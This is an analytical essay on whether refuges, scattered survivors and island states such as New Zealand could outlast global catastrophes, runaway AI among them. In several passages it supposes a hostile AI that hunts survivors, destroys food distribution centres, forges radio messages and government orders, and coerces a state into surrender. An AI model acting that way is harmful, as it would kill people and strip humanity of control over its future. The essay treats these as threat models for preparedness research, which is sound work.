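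Some disasters are too strong for a refuge to help. Besides runaway AI and alien invasion, his "overkill" class includes self-replicating nanomachines that consume the biosphere and physics experiments that destroy the planet. Earthquakes and hurricanes would leave more than enough people and equipment for recovery without a refuge. Climate change and nearby supernovae could damage the environment for longer than any refuge could hold out.

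A refuge would be most valuable if its occupants were the only survivors. Beckstead finds only two ways this might happen, through a pathogen engineered to kill everyone or a cobalt bomb, which is a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lived fallout. He doubts both, because the pathogen would have to reach every isolated people on Earth but not the refuge, and the fallout would probably spread too unevenly to kill everyone else. Turchin and Green think he underestimates these dangers, since synthetic biology is making engineered plagues easier to make and Russia has worked on a nuclear torpedo that could serve as a cobalt bomb.

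In a worldwide famine, a refuge would hold far less food than the grain, livestock and fish outside, but its occupants could keep it. Survivors elsewhere might fight over the remaining food, or share it so evenly that nobody had enough. A secret, remote refuge would avoid both problems, though an armed gang might also avoid them by seizing a grain elevator.

Beckstead thinks it extremely likely that more than one person in 10,000 would survive a social collapse. Most houses, farms and mines would remain. Many of the survivors would be farmers, hunters or survivalists, so he doubts that Hanson's carefully chosen foragers would add much, though the foragers might train other people. Unlike the scattered survivors, people in a refuge would already be together, equipped with food, tools and skills, and used to working as a group. Beckstead concedes that this coordination, along with isolation,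 may be the real value of refuges. He still finds it "somewhat doubtful" that refuges would be crucial, and guesses that money would do more good spent on preventing pandemics and nuclear war or on ways to expand food production quickly.

The range of disasters in which a refuge matters could be very narrow. Turchin and Green illustrate this roughly with asteroids. Asteroids ten kilometres across are about 30 times rarer than those one kilometre across, and those 100 kilometres across are about 30 times rarer again. If a submarine refuge is needed only for the middle size, then about 97 per cent of these impacts are too weak to require one, 3 per cent are in the useful range and 0.1 per cent would kill everyone anyway. There is no reason to expect AI catastrophes to follow the same pattern, but if Levin is right that most of them would kill either very few people or almost everyone, the useful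 range would be narrow for them too.

### An AI that fails, stops or does not search

Classifying runaway AI as "overkill" assumes that the AI is still running, aims to kill any survivors and can find them. If any of these assumptions is false, the catastrophe usually belongs in another of his classes.

Turchin and Green also consider a malicious superintelligence to be overkill, but they describe a lesser case in which a computer virus with some AI elements turns self-driving cars, household robots and military drones against people. With nobody left to build more machines or supply them with power, the machines soon stop, and submarines in remote parts of the deep ocean survive. People in a refuge might well survive too, but it is less clear that they would be needed, because machines that stopped so soon would also miss a great many people on land. Beckstead would presumably treat this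 as a social collapse, in which a refuge could offer at most an organised group.

Suppose instead that the AI wins and then stops killing. By then it would probably have destroyed the government bunkers, but smaller shelters might remain. Their occupants could not easily tell whether the AI had finished or was waiting for them. They could listen to the radio and send someone to look. Sending a message would be riskier. A group with five years of food would have to come out within five years, whatever it had learned, and the AI might then not let it rebuild much.

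An AI might also never look for survivors because it is occupied with other goals. If its industrial expansion makes the Earth's surface uninhabitable, a refuge only postpones its occupants' deaths. This is closer to Beckstead's class of long-term environmental damage than to overkill, though the occupants die in both cases. If the AI leaves for space or keeps to a few regions, people in a refuge could come out and start again, along with everyone else it had ignored.

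Hiding from an AI that searched for survivors would be difficult. Jebari wants his refuge's location to be a state secret, but with 150 new occupants a year, about 1,500 people would have lived there after a decade, and the reactor, food deliveries and lottery would all leave records. Swiss authorities already keep plans of which residents go to which shelter. Submarines are much better hidden, and Turchin and Green point out that they spend most of their time cut off from computer viruses and cyberattacks. But they would eventually need a port, and their ports are easy to find.

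Beckstead is therefore right about an AI that hunts people competently, and in effect right about one that consumes the planet. He is too pessimistic about the other cases, in which a refuge's occupants could well survive. The refuge would still have to meet his third condition, and most of the doubt is about whether it could.

### Shelters against disease

A sealed shelter would be more likely to protect people if an AI relied mainly on a pathogen. Recent designs are far cheaper than Jebari's refuge. One is meant to keep out mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the usual molecules of life, which immune systems might fail to recognise. It is an inflatable plastic room set up inside a garage, barn or warehouse. A fan draws in air through several filters in a row and keeps the pressure inside higher than outside, so air leaks out of any small hole instead of in.

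The filters have to stop almost every microbe, because the design assumes that a single one could multiply and kill everybody. In the worst dust storms, a cubic metre of air can hold about ten million living microbes. Four people would need at most 100,000 cubic metres of air a year, which at that concentration would carry 10¹² microbes. To keep the chance of any getting in to 1 per cent, the filters could let through no more than one in 10¹⁴. Filters for plutonium dust, also arranged in a row, came fairly close in tests at Los Alamos, letting through one particle in 10¹² on average and one in 10¹⁰ at worst. Protecting people from most natural or engineered diseases would take far less filtration.

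The materials for a six-person shelter would cost about $46,400, or less than $8,000 per person, including a power system and a store of food. A finished shelter from a manufacturer would cost more. The filter calculation covers one year, and critics of the design think it might work for a few months but probably not for several years. Fans and batteries fail, rubber seals become brittle, and the factories that made the spare parts might have closed permanently. Food is a bigger problem, because the occupants could grow some vegetables for vitamins but not enough to live on, and the best protective suits for trips outside let in about one particle in 50,000, which is billions of times more than the filters would. The designers reply that people inside could do many repairs themselves, and that it would be a success if 70 per cent of the shelters worked. They intend the shelters to keep people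 alive while somebody elsewhere finds a solution.

Switzerland already has trouble getting spare parts for its shelters, even with its industry intact. It has around 100,000 small shelters in single homes, and Swissinfo reports that the authorities would like to phase them out. Their ventilation units are more than 40 years old and need replacing, but nobody makes them any more.

Shelters may lack willing occupants as well as spare parts. In 2022 about 25 people with a professional interest in shelters met near Oxford to discuss protection from extreme pandemics. In *Biodefense Shelters*, vaniver, who attended, recalls asking who would live in a shelter or move their family into one, and nobody raised a hand. Vaniver came away thinking that shelters had little value, mainly because a plague might never reach the people already living on remote islands, and a new shelter would only add one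 more group to those. Vaniver's favorite idea was a quarantined island farm run by young people doing national service, who would know how to farm when the plague was over.

### When the doors open

Long confinement would leave a group older and less prepared to farm outdoors. Someone who entered Jebari's refuge at 30 and gardened under lamps for 20 years would leave at 50 with little or no experience of weather, pests or ploughing. Most of the women would be too old to have children, so the group would depend on children born underground, who would never have seen a field. Turchin and Green expect a submarine crew to come ashore within ten years, early enough for many of them to start families.

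If 100 people, most of them young adults, came out after a year or two onto land that could still grow crops, they would need food for at least one more year. At 600 grams of dry rice per person a day, that is 22 tonnes, which one large lorry could carry. A reasonable guess for the yield of grain grown without fertiliser is one tonne per hectare, so they would have to plant about 30 hectares to replace the rice, allowing for seed and losses. If 60 of them could each dig 150 square metres a day, turning the soil would take about five weeks. They could probably manage this, especially if they found a tractor with usable fuel, but one failed harvest could kill them all unless they had stored food for a second year.

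A group this size could maintain its seeds, library and medical supplies, teach its children to read, and salvage solar panels and hand tools. It could not spare many people for anything else. If as many of its workers farmed as in the pre-industrial societies Jehn describes, only 12 to 30 out of 60 would be left for building, cooking, nursing, teaching and repairs. Everyone would need to do several jobs, and the death of the only doctor or the best mechanic would be a disaster. A submarine crew would have the great advantage of a reactor. Turchin and Green suggest giving each refuge submarine an island with a dock, stores and fertile ground, where the reactor could supply the settlement with electricity.

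With 1,000 people, the same shares would leave 120 to 300 workers free, enough to staff a forge, a clinic with several nurses, a proper school and a small hydroelectric plant, and each trade could take apprentices. The group could also plant fields in several valleys, so that a single hailstorm would not destroy the whole harvest. But it would need 219 tonnes of food for its first year outside, and much more land within walking distance. Few shelters hold both a thousand people and that much food. The large Swiss shelters can hold that many people, but the private ones that advertise years of food are mostly much smaller. These figures do not show whether either group has enough people to last for centuries or to keep all its skills.

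What a refuge could achieve would also depend on who else was alive. If it held the only survivors, its 100 or 1,000 people would have to do everything themselves. If millions of others survived, it might be most useful for its radio, clean seed and people who knew how to organise a clinic. *Islands as refuges for surviving* reports a remark Jebari made in 2017 that refuges would matter as places to pass on culture and bring survivors together, even if many people lived through the catastrophe elsewhere. A refuge could then grow by taking people in, especially farmers, though some arrivals might carry disease and others might come to rob it. A thousand people with a forge and a hydroelectric plant could feed themselves and have electric light, but they could not make ball bearings for the turbine and would have to search the ruins for replacements when the old ones wore out.

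## Scattered survivors of industrial society

People would also be living in the ruins where a refuge group went looking for spare parts. Most people in rich countries have no long-term shelter to go to and have never grown more than a few vegetables, so those who survived the catastrophe would start with whatever food was in the kitchen. In 2020, Rodriguez published the most detailed study of how they might manage, with Lewis Dartnell as one of her supervisors.

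### The first days

A survivor in the suburbs of a large city would probably lose electricity within a day. Rodriguez points out in a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, that taps would run for longer where water flows downhill from a reservoir. Her study assumes that the world has a month's normal sales of bottled water in stock, at a million bottles a minute. That is about 43 billion bottles, or 11 each for four billion people, which would last less than four days at three bottles a day.

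After that, people would drink from rivers, ponds and rain barrels. Dartnell (2016), in *Why do we eat what we eat?*, suggests disinfecting the water with heavily diluted household bleach, or leaving it in a clear plastic bottle in the sun for a day or two. These methods wouldn't remove spilled fuel or chemicals, but either would help against cholera and typhoid, which would spread quickly once the sewers stopped working and a whole district used the same river.

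Few homes hold much food. In a 2025 British survey, 66 per cent of people said their household had enough food to last about three days without cooking, according to the National Audit Office's *Resilience of the food supply chain to disruptions* (2026). The British government is not well prepared either. In 2024 the department in charge of food decided that a full emergency plan would cost too much for the level of risk. Finland keeps about nine months' supply of grain, but whole grain is hard to use without a mill. Sweden has begun to build up its own grain reserves and is considering buying mobile mills as well.

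### The grace period

Dartnell calculates that the food left in an average supermarket could feed one person for 55 years. That is enough to feed 20,000 people for a day. NDTV's *UK Food Supply At Risk From War Or Climate Shocks, Report Warns* reports that Britain has around 12,000 supermarkets. If they were all average, they would hold about three and a half days of food for the whole population.

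The length of the grace period therefore depends mostly on how many people are sharing the food. A study by New York City (2016) found that the city's shops, restaurants and canteens hold four to five days of food for its 8.4 million residents. About 46 per cent of the city's food is chilled or frozen and would spoil soon after the power failed, which leaves about 2.4 days' worth. If New Yorkers keep as much at home as the British households in the survey, that adds about two days. If a fraction f of the residents survived and shared everything evenly, the food would last

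4.4 / f days.

Warehouse stock would add to this. Full Fact's *Is the UK's food supply hanging in the balance?* reports that British grocers' warehouses held roughly ten days of stock, based on figures published in 2012 that exclude fresh and chilled food. Using the same figure for New York gives 14.4 / f.

| Food counted | Half of residents alive (4.2 million) | 1 per cent alive (84,000) |
|---|---|---|
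| Shops, restaurants and homes | 9 days | Over 14 months |
| The same, plus warehouses | 29 days | Nearly 4 years |

People could extend these times by eating less. But the right-hand column is realistic only if the other 99 per cent died quickly, as they might in a plague. If they starved, they would have eaten most of the food first.

Food stocks are much larger outside cities. *How much food is there* compares two estimates of the world's food reserves, which come to about 8 and 11 months of normal consumption. Africa has about 4 months and Oceania about 32. If half of humanity died suddenly, the world's stocks would in theory last the survivors 16 to 22 months. Rodriguez's study gives several months to a year for a population in the billions, but in the interview she says food would last less than a week if half the population died. Less than a week seems about right for a city cut off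 from deliveries, but much too low for the world's grain.

Reaching the grain could be harder than finding it. After Russia's invasion, Ukraine had wheat stocks equal to 114 per cent of its yearly demand, but the fighting made food dangerous to move. An AI could deliberately make food harder to reach. NDTV reports that Britain's supermarkets depend on just 131 distribution centres, and that the food policy researcher Tim Lang has warned that these could become targets. An AI could destroy most of the food in the table's warehouse row by attacking these centres, without having to find any survivors.

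Other supplies would last longer. Rodriguez expects petrol to stay usable for about five years and diesel for ten, and most medicines to expire in one to ten years. Solar panels lose only about 1 per cent of their output each year.

### The first year

A city with half its people alive and no deliveries would have to empty within weeks. In her study, Rodriguez expects the survivors to fight over food until the supplies can support those who remain. Disaster sociologists mostly find that people cooperate, but she gives this evidence limited weight because people in ordinary disasters can expect help.

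By the time of the interview she was more hopeful. She argues that a person working alone can hardly grow enough food, and that robbers need other people to steal from. She also describes how quickly Hiroshima and Nagasaki recovered after the atomic bombs killed about a third of their people. Trains were running by about the second day, and the water pumps within a few days. But the rest of Japan could still send help, so this example has the same weakness as the other disasters.

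Readers of the study raised two further reasons for violence. Some survivors would want revenge, especially if they blamed another country or group for the catastrophe. Others might arm themselves because they feared their neighbours, who would arm in response, until they fought a war neither side wanted. An AI that was still active could encourage this with forged radio messages.

Disease would kill many people who had escaped both the attack and the fighting. Anyone who needed insulin or dialysis would be in immediate danger, and crowds on the move would pollute their own drinking water. If the AI had used a pathogen, people would also have good reason to avoid strangers when they most needed to work together. Some of the world's roughly 440 civilian nuclear reactors rely on backup generators to pump cooling water. Rodriguez thinks a few might melt down if those generators failed, which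 would kill people nearby and contaminate farmland but leave most regions habitable.

### Seed and the first harvests

The date of the catastrophe would affect survivors' grain stores and first harvest. World wheat stocks peak around October and are lowest in May. An attack in October would leave fuller stores and a winter to prepare fields. In May the stores would be much emptier, but northern farmers would already have crops in the ground. One reader of Rodriguez's study counts these crops as a huge extra reserve, along with about a billion cattle. Survivors would have to harvest the crops by hand, or find diesel and someone who could drive a combine harvester.

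In the interview, Rodriguez says that about 99 per cent of farm crops don't produce viable seed, and that she had put heirloom seeds, from older varieties that breed true, on a list of things to fetch in an emergency. That figure looks much too high, since wheat and most rice breed true. Hungry people eating their seed before spring would probably be a more common problem.

Few suburban gardens could feed a household. At the tonne per hectare assumed earlier for grain without fertiliser, a garden of 200 square metres would produce 20 kilograms, about a month's food for one person. The same garden planted with potatoes, at a guess of ten tonnes per hectare, would feed one person for about ten weeks. Survivors would therefore have to move to open fields at the edge of the city or beyond it. They could choose the best land if only 1 per cent of the population were alive, but if half were alive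 they would find other people already on it.

Cuba showed that a country can change its farming methods quickly. When it lost its Soviet supplies of fertiliser and machinery, it bred oxen to pull ploughs. Harvests fell a long way, but there was no mass starvation. However, Cuba had some warning, a working government, food rationing and people who knew how to handle oxen.

Rodriguez guesses that 5 to 25 per cent of survivors with no experience of farming, hunting or gathering could meet their basic needs while they learned. Their chances would depend heavily on how many mistakes they could make without starving. A group with four years of tinned food could lose two harvests to slugs and bad timing and still eat, but one with 29 days of food would starve before its first potatoes were ready.

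### Explorers who starved where others ate well

There is some evidence that even fit, well-equipped people can fail to learn in time. Rodriguez takes it from *The Secret of Our Success*, in which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes European expeditions that ran out of food in places where local people lived comfortably. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition became stranded in the Arctic and slowly died. The Inuit there knew how to find seals' breathing holes in the ice, and which sea ice was old enough to have lost most of its salt, so they could melt it for drinking water.

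Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861. They had been eating nardoo, a clover-like fern that was an ordinary food of the local Yandruwandha people. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* explains that nardoo contains an enzyme that breaks down thiamine (vitamin B1), which the Yandruwandha removed by preparing the plant carefully. According to State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides*, the explorers tried to copy the local people's nardoo cakes but didn't know that the seed had to be soaked. John King, the last of the party, went looking for the Yandruwandha after the other two died. They took him in, and a rescue party found him alive with them that September.

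Rodriguez doubts that survivors of a collapse would do as badly as the explorers. Many would have knives, lighters, tarpaulins, salt and warm clothes, and they could learn from books or from one another. To test this, she searched the *SAS Survival Handbook* for the facts that, on Henrich's account, would have saved the explorers, and found nearly all of them or close substitutes.

That test is easier than the one survivors would face, because she already knew which facts to look for. Burke's party knew that nardoo was food and had seen people eating it, but missed a step in preparing it whose purpose wasn't obvious. A large store of supplies also doesn't guarantee that people will use the time to learn, since the expeditions set out with plenty and their members still died.

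The comparison probably applies well to wild food but less well to farming. Someone who tried to live on unfamiliar roots and mushrooms could easily repeat Burke's mistake. Most people know that potatoes and wheat are safe to eat, though, and a gardener can explain the basics in an afternoon. Learning to judge the soil, save seed and keep grain dry through a winter takes longer. King's example suggests that the best plan would be to join people who already know how to live in the area. That might be fairly easy in much of India or Africa, where many city families have relatives on small farms. In a rich country there would be few farmers to ask, and most of them would be used to tractors, bought seed and fertiliser.

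### Rodriguez's three cases

Rodriguez considers three catastrophes, each defined by its initial damage, and asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation. She doesn't estimate how likely the catastrophes are, and she excludes any later catastrophe that might strike the survivors. Her estimates cover all survivors, including subsistence farmers.

| Dead at the start | Still alive | Other damage | Survivors she expects | Extinction within a generation |
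|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 4 billion | None | 10 to 100 million after fighting over supplies | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90 per cent | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99 per cent | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure and a temporary change in climate | Hundreds of thousands at first, then probably tens of thousands | "Fairly unlikely" |

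In the first case, her figures assume that civilization would collapse everywhere, which she doubts. In the second, she expects farming to remain possible in parts of the Southern Hemisphere. She assumes that the war would destroy 55 per cent of supplies because about that share of people live in nuclear-armed countries or their allies. In the third, food would spoil before so few people could eat it all, and the greater dangers would be droughts, storms and disease in the following decades.

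Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even if buildings and the climate are undamaged. With so few people left, failed harvests and natural disasters might wipe out every group. The forecasting tournament's threshold of 5,000 is just below this range. The range overlaps with her third case, in which she expects tens of thousands of people to remain but still thinks extinction fairly unlikely. Both estimates could be right, because people who had already farmed for decades would be much safer than the same number on the day after a catastrophe.

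Rodriguez acknowledges that much of this is judgement. The times she lists total roughly 13 to 23 hours, including five to ten on whether people could live without modern systems in the first case, one to two on violence, and about one each on whether scattered groups would meet and on natural disasters. She calls her estimates of supplies very rough, and admits in the interview to a bias toward optimism. Some of her figures also conflict. In the first case, she says fighting would reduce the population to 100 million at most, then allows that hundreds of millions might live by farming.

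One reader argued that the first case is far too gloomy. If half of humanity died and nothing else changed, each survivor would have twice as much stored food, farmland and easily reached fuel. Survivors could run the better half of the farms and power stations, and growing basic food takes only a small share of the world's work. The Black Death killed a huge part of Europe's population, but food production per person didn't collapse. Another reader replied that soldiers couldn't replace all the workers who stayed at home while the plague was spreading. If people stopped trusting anyone outside groups of about a hundred, he thought, they might have to hunt and gather, and would soon wipe out the animals and plants they ate.

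The first reader is probably right about an ordinary plague that ends. But an AI might release a plague while also attacking the power grid, and it could stop people from restoring the grid. Rodriguez's three cases start after the worst is over, so they apply best to survivors of an AI that has failed or stopped pursuing them. An AI that was still killing people would be the second catastrophe that she leaves out.

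### Specialists who cannot find one another

The main advantage of urban survivors is the range of things they know. A random thousand people from a modern city might include nurses, electricians, welders, a vet and a water engineer. But few of them could do much alone, because most skills depend on other people's.

Rodriguez struggled to think of jobs that were both essential and so rare that a catastrophe might wipe them out. The rarest skills, such as brain surgery, are often ones that survivors could do without, while many people know that germs cause disease. By her rough count, plenty of chemists with doctorates would remain even if 99 per cent of people died. She expected some essential jobs to be lost altogether only if the death toll reached around 99.99 per cent. She also tried to ask power companies how few people could run a power station, but they thought the question strange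 and wouldn't talk to her.

A country could have enough surviving specialists but have them too far apart to work together. Suppose one person in a thousand has a particular trade, and 6,000 people are left in Britain, roughly the number who would remain if 99.99 per cent died. Six of them would have the trade. If they were scattered at random, each would be about 100 kilometres from the nearest other. A random group of 100 survivors would have about a 10 per cent chance of including one. If restarting a small power station required three such trades, fewer than one group in a thousand would have all three.

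Rodriguez expects roads, reservoirs and old cities to draw scattered survivors together much sooner than chance would, especially while cars still ran. She estimates that if 800,000 people were spread evenly over the world's land in groups of ten, each group would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. For groups of a hundred, the area would be closer to the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. Radio could also help survivors find each other. Prisoners in the Second World War built receivers from razor blades, pencil graphite and scraps of wire, though somebody would still need a working transmitter to send anything. But an AI that was hunting people would watch the roads and reservoirs, and a transmitter would give away its users' position.

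Even a group that found all the right people would have to feed them. An engineer who has to grow and guard her own food can't spend months repairing a turbine, and her neighbours have no surplus to give her before it works. In the besieged towns of Bosnia in the 1990s, people made electricity by putting car engines in rivers. A few people can build a generator like that in a few days, while a power station would need a whole team for much longer.

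The best time to bring specialists together would be the grace period, while there was still leftover food and usable petrol. But people would also be most afraid of strangers then, and most in need of learning to farm. By the time a turbine engineer had grown enough surplus potatoes to live on while doing other work, the petrol might have gone bad, and the nearest electrician could be several days' walk away.

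## Island nations that keep a working state

New Zealand has about 5.1 million people. If one person in a thousand had a particular trade, the country would have about 5,000 people in that trade, compared with six among 6,000 scattered survivors in Britain. If the country still had working phones, shops and wages, a turbine engineer could work full time while other people grew and delivered food, and could find an electrician without walking for days. Schools and hospitals could train replacements, courts could settle who owned a field, and the government could send the remaining fuel to the farms.

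A country that keeps its government starts with nearly everything it had before the catastrophe, then begins to lose whatever depends on imports. How much it loses depends on whether its people can replace those imports before one failure causes others.

### The leading candidates

Much of the research on such countries comes from Matt Boyd, who founded the New Zealand consultancy Adapt Research, and Nick Wilson, a professor of public health at the University of Otago. In *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), they look for islands that could preserve a technological civilization through an extreme pandemic. They combine 14 international indices to score each country from 0 to 1. Australia scores highest, at 0.71, followed by New Zealand at 0.64 and Iceland at 0.58. The scores only compare countries with one another, so 0.71 doesn't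 mean a 71 per cent chance of survival.

COVID-19 was a mild test of the idea. *The great divide* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compares places that explicitly tried to exclude or eliminate the virus with places that didn't. In 2020 and 2021, the places that tried had 2.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected, and the others had 166.5 more. But the pandemic also gave a reason to distrust small differences between scores. Boyd, Baker and Wilson found in *The Global Health Security Index* that a widely used measure of epidemic preparedness predicted COVID-19 deaths in 142 non-island jurisdictions but not in 47 islands.

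The second ranking covers a loss of sunlight. *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) names Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as the most resilient island nations. According to their online account of the method, Boyd and Wilson took estimates of how much food each of 38 islands produces per person and reduced them by the losses crop models predict for a severe nuclear winter. They dropped any island left with less than 2,200 kilocalories per person a day. Then they compared islands on 13 factors, including energy supply, manufacturing, political stability, education and defence spending.

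The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu grow plenty of food but have little of the infrastructure or manufacturing an industrial society needs. Jehn and colleagues think they could maintain traditional ways of life after a global catastrophe, which would make them more like the subsistence communities described earlier than like Australia. Iceland has good institutions and infrastructure, but it lies far enough north to cool sharply.

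In *An Analysis of the Potential for the Formation of ‘Nodes of Persisting Complexity’*, King and Jones (2021) consider a slower disaster, in which environmental damage, scarce resources and fragile global systems bring down industrial society. Their "nodes" are places where favourable starting conditions might preserve some of the organisation and technology lost elsewhere. They shortlist New Zealand, Iceland, the United Kingdom, Australia and Ireland, and think New Zealand has the greatest potential. Their criteria include a secure and renewable energy supply, self-sufficiency in food and the ability to isolate the country, according to The Spinoff's *NZ tops list of societies likeliest to survive global collapse of civilisation*. Britain and Ireland look much worse if the disaster includes a nuclear winter, which would probably destroy most of their harvests.

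Australia is also the country named most often as resilient in the review by Jehn and colleagues. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as they point out, a small group of researchers wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand. Boyd is also a co-author of the review. Uruguay has many of the same advantages, but hardly anyone has studied it.

### New Zealand without ships

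New Zealand has plenty of food. Boyd, Ragnarsson and colleagues, in *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production* (2024), estimate that it exports about 34,100 kilojoules a day for each of its own residents and produces another 13,600 for people at home. New Zealanders eat about 8,700. They use a crop model that predicts a 61 per cent fall in yields in a severe nuclear winter. Applying that to all the country's food leaves

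(34,100 + 13,600) × (1 − 0.61) ≈ 18,600 kilojoules,

or about twice what people eat. The real margin could be smaller, since the model covers a few crops and sea fish, while dairy provides the largest share of New Zealand's food energy. The sum also assumes that farmers still have fuel.

Diesel would probably run out first. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all its refined fuel. Importers must hold 21 days' supply of diesel. *Impact of the Middle East conflict on our fuel security*, a page from the country's business ministry, explains that this can include fuel on ships in the surrounding waters.

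In 2026 a war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the crude oil for the Asian refineries that supply New Zealand. On 1 March the country officially had 54 days of diesel, but more than half of it was still at sea. RNZ (2026) reported that the country could make its fuel last about three to four weeks if supplies stopped completely. Supplies continued, and MBIE's *Fuel supply disruption response* describes them as stable after the government started the first phase of its response plan on 27 March, with people using less because prices had risen. The government is also paying for new tanks that would hold about nine more days of diesel, according to *Fuel Framework*, a commentary by the law firm Buddle Findlay. In Scoop's *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story*, Boyd complains that he and his colleagues published on this weakness in 2023 and that the foreign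 ministry modelled the same scenario in July 2025.

A year with no tankers at all would be much harder, but the country could still farm if its government rationed diesel quickly. The required stock of 213 million litres would last three weeks at the normal rate of use, or about seven months with a 90 per cent cut. Growing enough wheat for everyone and taking it to nearby mills would use only 5.4 million litres a year in a normal climate, because wheat needs less than half as much diesel as potatoes and about a seventh as much as milk. The stock would be enough for nearly 40 wheat harvests, but ambulances and food lorries would need some of it. Boyd and colleagues also say that people usually consider diesel good for only 6 to 24 months in storage, far less than the ten years Rodriguez expects. They note that the 2020 national fuel plan apparently left farm machinery off its list of critical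 users.

New Zealand could replace diesel with biodiesel from canola, an oilseed that tolerates frost. Farmers would need to plant about 4,600 hectares of it in a normal climate, or up to 35,000 in a severe nuclear winter, compared with roughly 710 in 2020. The 2020 harvest of 2,200 tonnes should provide enough seed, since planting the larger area would take 175 tonnes at about five kilograms per hectare. An existing plant near Christchurch can press about 14 million litres of canola oil a year, and the country would need between 5 and 17 million.

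Turning that oil into fuel would be difficult because New Zealand has very little biofuel capacity. Boyd and colleagues want refineries built in advance and recommend a study of how quickly production could expand afterwards. Canola takes most of a year to grow, so a useful supply would probably take at least one year and more likely two. By then the stored diesel would be near the end of its shelf life.

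Moving the food would be another problem. Most New Zealand wheat grows in the South Island, while about three-quarters of the people live in the North Island. Adapt Research (2024) warns that the country's transport depends on imported fuel and components, and that its inter-island shipping is badly unprepared for a global catastrophe. Growing more food near cities would help. A study of Palmerston North, an inland city of 91,000, found that land within about a kilometre could supply 80 per cent of the food it needed, according to Scoop's *Researchers ask how we could survive a nuclear war in Palmerston North*.

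Medicines would probably run short within months. A study reported by RNZ (2025) found that New Zealand could make none of its ten most widely prescribed drugs, which include aspirin, the antibiotic amoxicillin and the steroid prednisone. Local companies mostly package and test imported ingredients, many of which start from refined oil. Wilson suggests adapting a wood-processing plant or a steelworks to make some of the chemicals, or building a small refinery, but says all of these would be expensive (Otago Daily Times, *Medicine shortage would kill in crisis*). Nobody has published a timetable, but several years seems a reasonable guess for the first simple drugs, which would be too late for many people who depend on daily treatment.

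Machines would fail more slowly. New Zealand imports valves, lubricating oil, tyre rubber and electronics, and Boyd and Wilson say that it often flies in foreign experts to repair essential equipment. Wilson adds in a University of Otago (2023) announcement that the country can't make many of the replacement parts for its farm and food-processing machinery. A good machinist could copy a simple valve in a few days. Tyres would be much harder, and New Zealand couldn't make computer chips for decades at least, so people would have to keep some machines running by stripping others for parts.

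The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that it was hard to see why New Zealand wouldn't survive a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions intact. Boyd and Wilson disagree because they think a lack of fuel could stop repairs, failed repairs could cut power or communications, and frightened people might leave the cities and their jobs, until the country resembled an eighteenth-century farming society. A Toda Peace Institute update of a 1980s government study also concludes that recovery would be uncertain, even though fallout and cooling would be relatively minor.

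These studies describe how the country could fall that far, but they don't estimate how likely it is. Ord is too confident about the technology, much of which would wear out. But a fall to eighteenth-century conditions looks unlikely if the government can feed people for the first two years, since New Zealand would still have hydroelectric dams and millions of literate people.

### When the attacker is already inside the border

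None of these studies covers a hostile AI, so most of what follows is inference. Jehn and colleagues come closest, because they include large cyberattacks.

Distance would still help if the AI used missiles or a pathogen, but it would not slow a cyberattack through an undersea cable. Closing the border would not help if hostile software was already running in the country's banks, hospitals and power companies.

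Things would probably fail in a different order too. Card payments could stop within hours, long before diesel ran out. Boyd and Wilson note that some major New Zealand banks store important data abroad, so the banks might not know how much money their customers had. Shops would have full shelves but no easy way to sell anything. The government could issue paper ration cards, but printing and distributing them might take weeks, and it would need another way to feed people until then.

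A network controlled by an AI could do more damage than a dead one. Officials would know to send messengers if the phones were dead, but over working phones an AI could forge orders that sent fuel tankers to the wrong towns, or tell the army that the government had surrendered. Officials might do best to disconnect the country from foreign networks and shut down much of its own, though this would cut off bank records, weather forecasts and remote control of the grid. Engineers would then have to run the grid by hand, as they did in Ukraine, if its equipment still allowed it.

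Some qualities that raise a country's ranking could become weaknesses against a hostile AI. Boyd and Wilson measure communication by the share of people who use the internet, and they treat defence spending as an advantage. But heavy internet use gives the attacker more to exploit, and a capable military gives it a reason to attack. The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu have no armies and depend much less on digital systems, so they might keep functioning longer than Australia would, although at a much lower level of technology.

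Soares's worry that humans could build a second superintelligence applies more to a surviving state than to any other group of survivors. Australia has programmers, universities, data centres and the power stations to run them, and New Zealand has fewer of each. Either country could also shelter foreign scientists or help people elsewhere to resist. But neither could make advanced chips, so their ability to build a rival would decline as their computers wore out. A patient AI might wait for this to happen, but one that was less sure of its position might attack in the first few months, while the government was busy finding food and fuel.

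A government could also surrender. An AI might offer to leave the power on and let medicines through if officials handed over the data centres and accepted a ban on building computers. Most ministers would find that hard to refuse if hospitals were running out of antibiotics. The population might then live fairly well, with schools and courts still open, but it would have lost control of its future, as Sienicki and Sienicki describe.

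In *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, Boyd and Wilson argue for preparations that would meet basic needs in many kinds of disaster. This suits an AI catastrophe well, because nobody can know in advance which method the AI would use. Paper records, local food, manual controls and a stock of medicines would help against most methods, but would be little use against an AI that was determined to destroy the country and had the weapons to do it.

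### What such a country could rebuild

If the AI stopped working and New Zealand got through the first two years, the country could probably keep mains electricity, some mechanised farming, electric railways, basic surgery and schooling for every child. That is roughly the technology of the 1930s, with much better scientific knowledge and a shrinking supply of old electronics. This is a guess, and it depends partly on whether five million people are enough to maintain so many trades.

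Australia could probably keep more of its state working than New Zealand could. It has about five times as many people, and large supplies of coal, gas and iron ore. But fuel would be a problem, because in 2019 Australia imported more than ten times as much refined oil, by energy content, as it exported. Its alliance with the United States also makes it a more likely target in a nuclear war, and it would still have droughts, floods and bushfires.

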